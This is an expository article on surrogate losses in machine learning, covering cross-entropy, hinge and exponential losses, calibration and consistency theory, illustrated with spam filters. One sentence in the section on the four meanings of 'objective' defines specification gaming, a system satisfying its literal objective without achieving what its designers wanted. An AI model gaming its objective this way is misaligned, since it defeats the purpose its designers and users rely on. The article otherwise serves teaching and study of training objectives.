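# Surrogate losses and the quantities practitioners want optimized

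## Losses, targets and the four things called the objective

A surrogate loss is a quantity that engineers minimize when training a machine-learning system, in place of one they care about more but cannot easily minimize. Zhong (2025) writes in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that most learning algorithms rely on such a substitute, typically because the target is computationally hard to optimize or lacks the smoothness that optimization methods need. For example, an email provider that wants few misfiled messages trains its spam filter on a logarithmic penalty, and a company that wants a helpful chatbot begins by training a network to predict the next word of a text. The substitute often works well enough that people stop mentioning it, and they then use the word "objective" both for what the computer calculates and for what its owners want.

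### Models, losses and slopes

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote down, but for some tasks nobody knows the rules. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, which is to write a program whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, and have a second program set those numbers from examples. A model is the first program with its parameters fixed at particular values, and a family of models is the set of all models that can be produced by changing those values.

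A simple spam filter has one adjustable weight for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, and the sigmoid function converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the message is spam. If that number exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the filter quarantines the message. Cormack (2008) notes in *Email Spam Filtering* that many real filters also compute a graded score and then apply a threshold, which users can sometimes adjust.

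To set the parameters, the engineers need messages already labeled as spam or legitimate. They also need a loss, a function that takes one prediction and one true label and returns a number. The number is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The risk is the expected loss over the whole population of cases, and the empirical risk is the average loss over a sample.

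Risk: R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Empirical risk: R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, x a message, y its label, ℓ the loss and n the number of messages in the sample. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) says that outside learning theory, people often say "loss function" when they mean the empirical risk.

Training then usually uses gradient descent. For each parameter, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of these slopes. The algorithm repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time, and it can make progress only where at least one slope is nonzero.

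### Why accuracy gives no slope

The obvious way to judge a spam filter is by its accuracy, the share of messages it files correctly. The matching loss is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when the filter misfiles a message and 0 otherwise. Its average is the error rate, which equals one minus the accuracy.

Suppose the filter misfiles 40 of 1,000 training messages, and the algorithm raises the setting for "refinance" by a millionth. Every message with that word gets a slightly higher score, but unless one was already extremely close to the threshold, no message changes folders and the count stays at 40. The slope is zero for this word and for every other, so the algorithm has no direction to move in and stays where it is. When a message crosses the threshold, the count jumps, and the slope is undefined at the jump. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification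 problem* (He and Little, 2023) states that the gradients are zero everywhere they exist.

One could search for the best setting without using slopes. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, this is NP-hard as the number of features grows, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves a stronger version of the result. It is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that labels 51% of the examples correctly, barely better than chance, even when some rule as simple as "spam if it contains this word and that word" gets 99% of them right. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier on ordinary email. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) also notes that the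 known NP-hardness proofs covered only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms free to return any rule, the case for hardness rested on cryptographic and similar assumptions.

He and Little nevertheless wrote an exact algorithm. Its running time grows as N^(D+1), where N is the number of examples and D the number of features. With 150 examples and three features, the worst case takes 1.2 seconds, compared with nearly 317 years for an earlier exact method. With 1,000 messages and ten features, the same formula gives 10³³ steps, and a spam filter with one feature per word has thousands of features. On six small real datasets, the largest with 975 examples, the exact classifier beat logistic regression (a linear model trained on a surrogate) by between 0.4 and 7 percentage points of training accuracy. In most cases it also did better on new data. Using a surrogate therefore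 loses some accuracy, at least for linear models on small data, but people accept the loss because the exact method would never finish on anything larger.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, suggest that the 0-1 loss is hard to minimize because it is a step function. Replacing it with a convex surrogate makes the average loss of a linear model convex too, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. They also give a statistical reason, which is that a well-behaved surrogate limits overfitting. Statisticians can then bound the resulting classifier's error even for model families so rich that directly minimizing training errors would carry no such guarantee. Deep networks lose the convexity because their outputs are not linear in their parameters, but the surrogate still provides a gradient for training. Some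 researchers still want to use the 0-1 loss itself. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) builds a smooth version of it, starting from the squared loss.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The usual surrogate for a classifier's error rate is cross-entropy. Let p be the filter's probability that a message is spam, and let the label y be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The loss on one message is −log p if it is spam and −log(1 − p) if it is not. Over n messages:

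L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

For any message, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero. With natural logarithms, the loss on a spam message is 0.11 if the filter gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 at 0.01. The loss rises without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the sigmoid and the logarithm are both smooth, so this loss has a slope everywhere and falls steadily as predictions improve, whereas the 0-1 loss changes only at the threshold.

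*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the slope for logistic regression, to which each example contributes (p − y)x, where x is now the list of the example's features. A legitimate message that the filter scores at 0.9 therefore affects the parameters one and a half times as strongly as a similar one scored at 0.6, and a message whose score is close to its label has almost no effect. Under the 0-1 loss, the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 count as the same mistake.

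Cross-entropy also has a general form, for any number of classes. Write P for the true probabilities of the labels and Q for the model's:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The two formulas differ only by the entropy of P, H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y), which is the uncertainty in the labels themselves:

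H(P, Q) = H(P) + D_KL(P‖Q)

H(P) does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence. The lowest attainable cross-entropy risk is the average entropy of the labels. *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling* (2025) explains that only a model that predicts the true probabilities attains this minimum.

If 80% of messages with a certain wording are spam and the filter gives each a spam probability of 0.5, its expected cross-entropy on them is 0.693, of which 0.500 is entropy and 0.193 is KL divergence. Swapping P and Q in the formula changes the divergence to 0.223, because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order of its arguments.

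### Rewards in place of labels

In reinforcement learning a system learns by acting, with no labeled answers to copy. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each available action. A reward is a number that the system receives after an action. The expected return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, averaged over the chance in both the policy and its surroundings:

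J(π) = E_π[ Σₙ r(Sₙ, Aₙ) ]

Here π is the policy, r is the reward, and Sₙ and Aₙ are the situation and the action at step n. Some versions discount later rewards. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) points out that a high reward in the distant future can outweigh mediocre ones now, because the sum runs over the whole course of events. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the search for the best policy as an instance of maximizing expected utility, the standard rule of decision theory. Higher values are better, so flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimize.

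### Four things called the objective

*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that "loss function", "cost function" and "objective function" are used interchangeably "without any real consequence". That is mostly true within a single training script, but not when somebody asks what a system was trained to do, because "objective" can mean at least four different things. Zhang and colleagues call minimizing the error rate the most common objective in classification, then explain two sentences later that people often optimize a "surrogate objective" instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that the expected return is sometimes called the "objective function" too.

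| Name | What it is | For the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Computed loss | The number that the training code evaluates on a batch and differentiates | Average cross-entropy on 256 labeled messages |
| Population risk | The expected value of that loss over all the cases that matter | Expected cross-entropy over all the mail the filter will meet |
| Formal target | The mathematically defined quantity that the loss stands in for | The share of that mail that the filter misfiles |
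| Intended purpose | What practitioners want the system to be good for, with or without a formula | Users get the mail they want and are spared the rest |

The computed loss and the population risk use the same formula, but the computed loss applies it to a sample of messages and the population risk applies it to the whole population. Nobody can evaluate the population risk, because the population includes messages that have not arrived yet.

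The formal target has a different formula. Blocking a real message is usually worse than letting a piece of spam through, so researchers have counted it as 1, 9 or 999 errors, as *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* recounts. If λ is that count, the filter minimizes the expected weighted error count by quarantining a message only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* reports that one research group used the 0.999 threshold. One training run with one computed loss can produce all three filters, so somebody who read only the training code could not tell which formal target the engineers had.

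Engineers can also write the costs into the loss itself, but this can backfire. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) examines a system that advises on pneumonia from X-rays. Weighting the loss by the costs of false positives and false negatives shifts the system's choices in the right direction, given what it has learned. But it can also reduce how much the system learns from the images, so the engineer may end up worse off as measured by those same costs.

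Intended purposes are harder to define than any of this. Kumaran (2022), a product manager at Google, writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that the filters exist to keep out unwanted, unsolicited or dangerous messages "so that users can focus on the content they wish to receive". Cormack observes that the typical user's definition of spam is no more formal than "I know it when I see it", and that people disagree significantly over perhaps as many as 3% of messages. Cormack denies that this makes evaluating filters a matter of taste, which seems right, since people broadly agree on the other 97%. But Gmail's filters learn from what users mark as spam, and those clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a purpose with no agreed formula.

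A formal target can differ greatly from the purpose behind it. Fawcett combined a year of spam from a public archive with his own legitimate mail and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. In the worst of those weeks, a filter that quarantined every message would be about 99% accurate but would deliver no mail. Penalizing lost mail more heavily fixes that example, but only the user knows how large the penalty should be. Fawcett also reports an argument from an executive at a filtering company that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then have to check the quarantine themselves. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers wanted. CSET, a research center at Georgetown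 University, attributes the difficulty to the limits of precise mathematical language, which for many tasks does not capture the nuances of what designers intend.

A good deal of theory does not depend on what training is for. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) considers a learning algorithm that may aim to minimize either the surrogate or the 0-1 risk itself, and says that for questions of generalization "its purpose does not matter", only that it turns a dataset into a model. That is reasonable for a theorem about error on new data, but it leaves open which of the four quantities should be called the objective. Philosophers' theories of what artifacts are for bear on that question.

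### Four questions about any substitution

Substitutions differ a great deal in how safe they are, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Do the substitute and the target share an optimum? If engineers drove the surrogate as low as it can go, would the target be at its best too? For classification, a body of work called consistency theory addresses exactly this. Where the target is a purpose without a formula, the question has no exact answer, though people still have to make a judgment.

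2. Does partial progress on one carry over to the other? Real training runs stop short of the bottom. A model's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest attainable, and one wants to know how much excess risk on the target can remain once the surrogate's excess risk is down to a given level.

3. What surplus preferences does the substitute have? A surplus preference is a ranking that the surrogate imposes between models that the target scores as equal, or ranks the other way. Two filters that sort every message correctly are equally accurate, yet their cross-entropies differ if one gives its spam a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Such a ranking may be a nuisance or a benefit, depending on what the filter is for.

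4. What do practitioners do when the two conflict? They might keep the model with the lower loss or the one with the higher accuracy, or they might stop training early or change the loss. What they do is some evidence of which quantity they were treating as the objective all along.

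## Logistic, hinge and exponential loss in place of two-class error

Theorists understand surrogate losses best when there are only two labels, such as spam and legitimate mail. In that case, they know exactly which losses lead to the most accurate possible classifier. They can also bound a classifier's error when its surrogate risk is close to the minimum.

### Scores, margins and unavoidable errors

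The theory uses slightly different notation from the cross-entropy formula. The label y is now 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the filter gives each message a score f(x), which can be any number. It quarantines the message if the score is positive. The product y·f(x) is the margin. A positive margin means that the filter filed the message correctly, and a large one means that it did so with a score far from zero. The three best-known surrogates depend only on the margin, written here as α:

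Logistic loss: φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α))

Hinge loss: φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0)

Exponential loss: φ(α) = e^(−α)

The logistic loss is cross-entropy in the new notation, with the sigmoid function turning the score into the probability p. The support vector machine, a method for separating the two classes by a wide gap, uses the hinge loss. AdaBoost minimizes the exponential loss as it combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

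Researchers used to defend these losses as upper bounds on the 0-1 loss, perhaps after some rescaling, so that a low surrogate risk guarantees a low error rate. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, objected that minimizing an upper bound is quite different from minimizing the original function, especially when the bound is loose. An example from Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, shows how loose it can be. Suppose that 70% of the messages with a certain wording are spam. The best a filter can do is quarantine all of them and misfile 30%. But the lowest attainable hinge risk on these messages is 0.6, so the bound guarantees only that the filter misfiles at most 60%, whereas tossing a coin would misfile 50% on average.

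The 30% in this example is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. Lin points out that an error rate of 0.2 may be excellent when the classes overlap heavily and very poor when they are almost separable. A useful theory therefore has to work with excess error, the difference between a filter's error rate and the Bayes risk.

### What a wrong sign costs

Bartlett and colleagues reduce the problem to a single input. They let the filter be any function at all, so the score it gives one message places no constraint on the score it gives another. Minimizing the surrogate risk then amounts to finding the best score for each message separately. If a message has probability η of being spam, the expected loss of giving it the score α is the conditional surrogate risk:

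C_η(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

Let H(η) be the lowest value that this can reach or approach. Let H⁻(η) be the lowest value when the score must have the wrong sign, which for a message that is probably spam means zero or below. The loss is classification-calibrated if

H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2.

If a surrogate loss is classification-calibrated, predicting the less likely class always gives a higher expected surrogate loss than the minimum achievable. This property is different from having calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies.

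If a message has a 0.7 probability of being spam, its conditional risk under the exponential loss is 0.7e^(−α) + 0.3e^α, where α is the score. The slope is zero where e^(2α) = 7/3, so the best score is ½ ln(7/3), or about 0.42, and the minimum risk H is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917. Among scores of zero or below, the minimum risk H⁻ is exactly 1, at a score of zero. The risk rises as the score becomes more negative, reaching 1.27 at −0.42. The gap between H⁻ and H is therefore about 0.083. Bartlett and colleagues show that H⁻ exceeds H at every probability except 1/2, so the exponential loss is calibrated.

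There is no need to repeat this calculation for convex losses, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. These conditions are sufficient because the slope of the conditional risk at a score of zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative for a message that is probably spam. Raising the score above zero therefore lowers the risk, and convexity ensures that no negative score gives a lower one. The loss's slope at zero is −1 for the exponential and hinge losses and −1/2 for the logistic loss, so all three are calibrated.

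A loss can be strictly convex and always fall as the margin grows, yet still fail as a surrogate for two-class error. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for margins α up to zero and e^(−α) above, which has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from −2 to −1. For any message with a spam probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero. A filter that minimized this loss perfectly would give the same score to messages that are 40% likely to be spam and messages that are 60% likely, so no rule based on that score could classify both kinds correctly.

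Calibration does not require convexity either. The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(kα) for a positive constant k, flattens out on both sides and is still calibrated. Lin proves that a loss can even penalize "too correct" scores very heavily and mistakes only slightly, and still lead to the most accurate rule. The squared loss, (1 − α)², behaves a little like this. It is 9 for a correctly filed message with a margin of 4, and 2.25 for a misfiled one with a margin of −0.5.

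### Converting excess loss into excess error

Calibration guarantees that the most accurate filter lies at the bottom of the surrogate. Real training stops somewhere above the bottom, and for that situation Bartlett and colleagues prove an inequality. Write R(f) for the filter's error rate, R* for the Bayes risk, R_φ(f) for the surrogate risk and R_φ* for its lowest attainable value. Then for every filter and every distribution of messages and labels,

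ψ( R(f) − R* ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

The function ψ depends only on the loss. For a convex, calibrated loss it is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H( (1 + θ)/2 )

If a message has a 0.7 probability of being spam, a filter that delivers it is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%, an excess error of 0.4. This mistake raises the exponential risk by at least ψ(0.4), or about 0.083. The proof extends this bound to the whole population by averaging over all messages and using the convexity of ψ.

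A loss is calibrated exactly when ψ is positive for every θ above zero. In that case, whatever the distribution, the excess error goes to zero whenever the surrogate's excess risk does. This property is Bayes consistency, so calibration and Bayes consistency are equivalent for two-class margin losses. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári recount that Steinwart extended the approach in 2007 with what he called calibration functions. For each tolerance ε, a calibration function gives a level of excess surrogate risk below which the excess error must be less than ε. The definition also covers problems with more than two classes. For the convex two-class losses here, the largest possible calibration function is ψ.

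For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). Suppose that training brings the exponential risk to within 0.005 of its minimum. Solving ψ(θ) = 0.005 gives an excess error of at most about 0.1, so the filter may still misfile up to about 100 more messages in every 1,000 than the best possible filter. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the same excess risk guarantees an excess error of at most 0.005, or five extra messages in every 1,000. To get that guarantee from the exponential loss, the engineers would have to reduce its excess risk to about 0.0000125, 400 times lower.

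*Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) contains an earlier bound that gives nearly the same figures. The excess error is at most √(2 × excess risk) for the exponential and logistic losses, and at most the excess risk itself for the hinge loss. Zhang also derives the score that minimizes each loss at a given probability.

| Loss | Best score at η = 0.7 | Best score at η = 0.99 | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error when excess risk is 0.005 |
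|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.42 | 2.30 | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.100 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 4.60 | ½[(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) + (1 + θ) ln(1 + θ)] | 0.100 |
| Squared | 0.40 | 0.98 | θ² | 0.071 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | θ | 0.005 |

The figures in the last column are worst cases. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound holds for all distributions, and a simple example reaches the limit. If every message has a 55% probability of being spam and the filter gives them all a score of zero and delivers them, it misfiles 55% of them, while the best filter misfiles 45%. Yet its exponential risk is only 0.005 above the minimum. Nearly every real message is less ambiguous than that. If no message had a spam probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the guaranteed limit on excess error would fall from 0.1 to about 0.024 by the same reasoning.

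An excess risk of 0.005 is harder to reach under some losses than others, so it doesn't follow that the hinge loss is 20 times better. Bartlett and colleagues find that a strongly curved loss has a worse ψ, but that its excess risk can shrink faster as the training sample size n grows, in proportion to 1/n rather than the rate closer to 1/√n of a flatter loss. Taking the square root of 1/n gives 1/√n, so the two effects can cancel. When few messages are ambiguous, the curved losses may even do better.

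Theorists have nevertheless argued for the hinge loss and its relatives. *Are Loss Functions All the Same?* calls the hinge loss "the loss of choice" for classification, with a convergence rate much better than the squared loss's and practically the same as the logistic loss's. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* suggests that losses made of flat pieces, such as the hinge loss, are optimal in many cases, because sufficiently curved losses can only achieve a square-root bound. Reid and Williamson (2009), however, give a precise definition of the best surrogate and find problems on which convex surrogates are incommensurable.

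Lin's simulations suggest that the best loss depends on the data and the training method. In one set, Lin trained boosted decision trees on 500 points with eight features, 100 times for each of four underlying distributions. The squared, logistic and exponential losses all did significantly better than the hinge loss. In another set, Lin used smooth decision functions instead of trees and compared only the squared and hinge losses. The hinge loss did better in both comparisons where the true class probability η jumped abruptly between two values. When η varied smoothly, the squared loss did better in one comparison, and the other showed no significant difference. Lin attributes this to the scores that minimize each loss. The squared loss is minimized by 2η − 1, which is easy to approximate when η is smooth, while the minimizer of the hinge loss always switches suddenly between −1 and 1. That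 seems plausible, though these were small artificial problems, and Lin called them only a first step. In any case, ψ alone is a poor guide to which loss will give the most accurate classifier.

### Does a shared optimum make a shared objective?

An engineer might use Bayes consistency to argue that a filter trained on the exponential loss was trained for accuracy. This argument assumes that the loss and the error rate have the same ideal solution, and that two quantities with the same ideal solution amount to the same objective.

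The claim about ideal solutions has strong support. The theorem covers every distribution, so the engineer can rely on it without knowing anything about the mail. The converse also holds. If a loss is not calibrated, then on some distribution a sequence of filters can approach the lowest possible surrogate risk while their error rates stay above the Bayes risk.

Every spam filter that minimizes the exponential risk also minimizes the error rate, but many filters that minimize the error rate have an exponential risk far above the minimum. Lin observes that good classification requires only that the score have the right sign. Suppose a filter gives a score of 5 to every message that has a 0.7 probability of being spam. The sign is right, so the excess error is zero, but the exponential risk on those messages is about 44.5, compared with a minimum of 0.917.

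The theorem also assumes ideal conditions. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish the errors that come from a finite sample, a limited family of models and the use of a surrogate. They set aside the first two to isolate the effect of the surrogate. This is sensible for theoretical work, but every real filter is trained on a finite sample and chosen from a limited family of models.

If even the best filter in a family has an exponential risk 0.05 above the minimum over all functions, the theorem's bound on excess error never falls below about 0.31, however much data the engineers collect. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári acknowledge this limitation of calibration functions, and later researchers have worked on H-consistency, which makes the comparison within the family. Nobody knows the lowest attainable risk for real email, so engineers also cannot calculate the excess from a training run.

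When the family of models is small enough, minimizing a calibrated loss can select the worse classifier. Zhang imagines a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time and two models, one that gives heads a probability of 1 and another that gives it 0.1. Predicting the likelier side produces errors on 0.1% of tosses with the first model and 99.9% with the second. But the first model gives tails a probability of 0, so its logarithmic loss becomes infinite as soon as one tail turns up, and minimizing that loss selects the second model. The logistic loss is calibrated, but calibration doesn't prevent this because neither model gives the true probability.

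It is hard to defend the premise that losses with the same optimal decisions have the same objective, because all calibrated losses would then share one objective with the error rate and with each other. Lin found that almost every margin loss in the literature is calibrated, yet these losses can have different ideal scores for the same message. For a message with a 0.99 probability of being spam, the ideal score is 4.60 under the logistic loss and 1 under the hinge loss. Both losses are consistent with accuracy, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either.

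A shared optimum does not always identify the target either. A filter that minimizes the logistic risk over all functions gives the true spam probability for every message, so moving the threshold makes it optimal for any of the penalties on lost mail mentioned earlier. The logistic loss therefore shares an optimum with all of those targets, although the engineers had at most one of them in mind.

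People can also reach a shared optimum unintentionally. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, studies cases in which optimizing one criterion automatically optimizes another. Some engineers replace the average loss with a criterion that gives extra weight to the worst cases, and Holland shows that under certain conditions, optimizing that criterion still minimizes the probability of error. These engineers wanted protection against bad cases, so it would be odd to call accuracy their objective just because the solutions coincided.

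Equally accurate filters can also have different surrogate losses, and consistency does not account for this difference. Zhang shows that under the hinge loss, scores tend to cluster at 1 and −1 unless a message is nearly certain to belong to one class. Messages that are 70% and 90% likely to be spam get similar scores, so the score is an unreliable guide to the probability of spam. The logistic and exponential losses preserve that information, but the scores that minimize them are very large in magnitude when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

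This does not affect two-class accuracy, but it matters when somebody uses the scores for something else. Suppose an engineer trains one hinge-loss classifier for each of three mail folders and files each message in the folder with the highest score. If a message has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three folders, the ideal score is −1 for each folder, so the engineer has no basis for choosing. Zhang gives this as a reason the method fails whenever no class has a probability above one half.

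Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody proposed consistency as a sufficient condition. Bartlett and colleagues call calibration "a minimal condition", and *EnsLoss* (Dai, 2024) describes it as widely regarded as a necessary minimal condition for a loss function. This answers the complaint that too many losses pass, since a minimal condition is supposed to admit many candidates. But defenders who make this reply also give up the engineer's argument, because a loss can meet a minimal condition for being a good substitute for accuracy without being the same objective as accuracy.

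The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every distribution. The kinked loss described earlier fails on messages with a spam probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If a mailbox contained no such messages, minimizing that loss would produce the best possible filter. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017), which deals with outputs more complicated than a single label, suggests that an inconsistent surrogate might sometimes be the better choice.

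How engineers use the losses reveals more about their objective. Lin notes that they typically train on one loss and then use the misclassification rate to choose settings such as how smooth the decision function should be. They keep the classifier chosen this way even if it is far from the one that minimizes the training loss. Steinwart (2013), in *Some Remarks on the Statistical Analysis of SVMs and Related Methods*, similarly refers to "a loss describing our learning goal" and gives the 0-1 classification loss as one of the two best-known examples.

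Dai goes further and uses no fixed surrogate. His method draws a new convex, calibrated loss at random for every training step, partly because it is hard to know in advance which loss will work best. Every loss it draws is consistent with accuracy. Dai tested the method on images of cats and dogs and on the other pairs of categories in the same collection. For almost all the pairs, it produced classifiers that were more accurate on new images than those trained with a fixed logistic, hinge or exponential loss. On the cats and dogs, training accuracy had largely settled at 100% after a few passes through the data. From then on, the losses differed mainly in how they ranked classifiers that were equally accurate on the training images, and those rankings still affected accuracy on new images.

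## Surrogates that lose the guarantee with limited models, many classes or adversarial inputs

The guarantees for two-class error assume that there are only two labels, the filter can be any function, and nobody tampers with the messages. If any of these assumptions fails, a loss that was a safe substitute for the error rate may no longer be one.

### Three or more classes

Crammer and Singer extended the hinge loss to many classes. The model gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. If y is the true class and s_j is the score of class j, the loss is

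L(y, s) = max{ 0, 1 − s_y + max_{j≠y} s_j }

The loss is zero if the true class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least 1. With two classes, it is the ordinary hinge loss applied to the difference between the scores.

Suppose a message belongs in one of three mail folders, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the most accurate choice is the first folder. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whichever folder is right, so the expected loss is 1.0. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 pick the first folder, and the loss is 0 if that folder is right and 2 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. No set of scores has an expected loss below 1.0, so equal scores minimize it even though they don't pick the first folder.

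A near-tie can also give the wrong folder the highest score. If the third folder's score is ε above the other two, the expected loss is 1 + 0.4ε, which approaches the minimum as ε shrinks. But however small ε is, the model misfiles such messages 70% of the time instead of 60%. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, use a similar example to prove that the loss is not Bayes consistent.

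The Crammer-Singer loss can fail when no class has a majority. Giving a class with probability p a lead of t over the others, for t up to 1, changes the expected loss by (1 − 2p)t, so a lead lowers the loss only if p is above one half. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári report that the loss is consistent on distributions where some class always reaches that level. Cross-entropy doesn't need this condition, because it is minimized at the true probabilities, which rank the most likely class first.

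### Training only linear models

Minimizing a calibrated loss can select the worse classifier when the family of models is very small, as in Zhang's coin example. Long and Servedio found that this can also happen with ordinary linear models.

They used a problem that looks easy, with ten classes and 100 features. They gave each class a list of 100 weights and labeled every example with the class whose weighted sum was highest, so a linear model could classify every example correctly. All ten lists were random mixtures of the same two lists, which made some classes very similar. They trained linear models on 10,000 examples and tested them on another 10,000, repeating this for five random problems.

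Across five problems, the Crammer-Singer loss produced an average test accuracy of 94.4%, while the one-versus-all logistic loss, which is Bayes consistent, produced 87.5%. On one of the problems, the Crammer-Singer loss reached 94.2% and the one-versus-all loss 82.6%. The one-versus-all loss adds up a separate two-class logistic loss for each class, unlike multi-class cross-entropy, which compares all the classes at once.

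Long and Servedio attribute the result to the similarity between classes. A good linear model for this problem tends to give an example high scores for several classes. The Crammer-Singer loss is zero once the true class's score leads by 1, however high the other scores are, whereas training on the one-versus-all loss keeps pushing the other scores down.

More data would not always help. Long and Servedio construct a second problem, with eight classes spaced evenly around a circle, four of them common and four rare. A linear model can classify every point correctly, but the one with the lowest one-versus-all logistic risk over the whole population misclassifies all four rare classes, which make up 20% of the cases.

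They also prove that the Crammer-Singer loss cannot fail in this way if some model in the family is always right and the family includes every rescaled version of its models. Multiplying the perfect model's scores by a large enough number makes the true class lead by more than 1 on nearly every example, so the average loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a model with an average loss near zero also has an error rate near zero. Lin criticized this upper-bound argument, but it works here because the minimum is zero.

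Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, make the result look less paradoxical. The Crammer-Singer loss is consistent on data like Long and Servedio's, where every example has one certainly correct class, because that class has a probability above one half. Zhang and Agarwal also trace the failure of the other loss, one-versus-all, to the models it was paired with. In a linear model with several classes, the boundary between one class and all the rest is usually bent, but one-versus-all training with linear scores can only produce a straight one. They replaced each class's score with its smallest lead over any other class, which adds no parameters and still yields a classifier that can be rewritten as a linear model. In an example with four classes and two features, this raised accuracy on new data from 88.6% to 98.6% with the same loss.

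Their comparison of four losses shows how loosely the different kinds of consistency are related:

| Loss | Consistent on every distribution | Consistent when labels are certain | Linear scores recover a perfect linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crammer-Singer | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-versus-all logistic | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-versus-all hinge | No | Yes | No |

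### Bounds for a particular family

Researchers have since looked for guarantees that compare a model with the best one in its own family, H. Write R*(H) for the lowest error rate in the family and R_φ*(H) for its lowest surrogate risk. An H-consistency bound states that for every model h in H,

R(h) − R*(H) ≤ f( R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) )

where f is a function that never decreases. Most theorems of this type need a correction, the minimizability gap:

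M_φ(H) = R_φ*(H) − E_x[ lowest expected loss at x of any model in H ]

The first term is the lowest risk a single model can achieve over all messages. The second is the average risk if engineers could pick the best model in the family for each message. The gap is zero if one model is the best choice for every message.

For example, suppose that half of all messages are certainly spam and half are certainly legitimate, and that every model in the family gives all messages the same score. The best single score is zero, which has a logistic risk of ln 2, or about 0.693. If we could choose a separate model for each message, the risk could get arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap is ln 2.

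Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first such bounds for multi-class cross-entropy. If the gaps are zero, a model's excess error within the family is at most √(2 × excess cross-entropy). This is the same bound as for the two-class logistic loss, and it holds however many classes there are. In general, the bound is

R(h) − R*(H) + M₀₋₁(H) ≤ √( 2( R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H) ) )

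where M₀₋₁ is the same gap for the 0-1 loss. In the example with identical scores, the right-hand side is at least 1.18, even for the model with the lowest cross-entropy. The left-hand side is just the error rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Zhong describes the gap as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize", since it depends on the family and on the unknown distribution.

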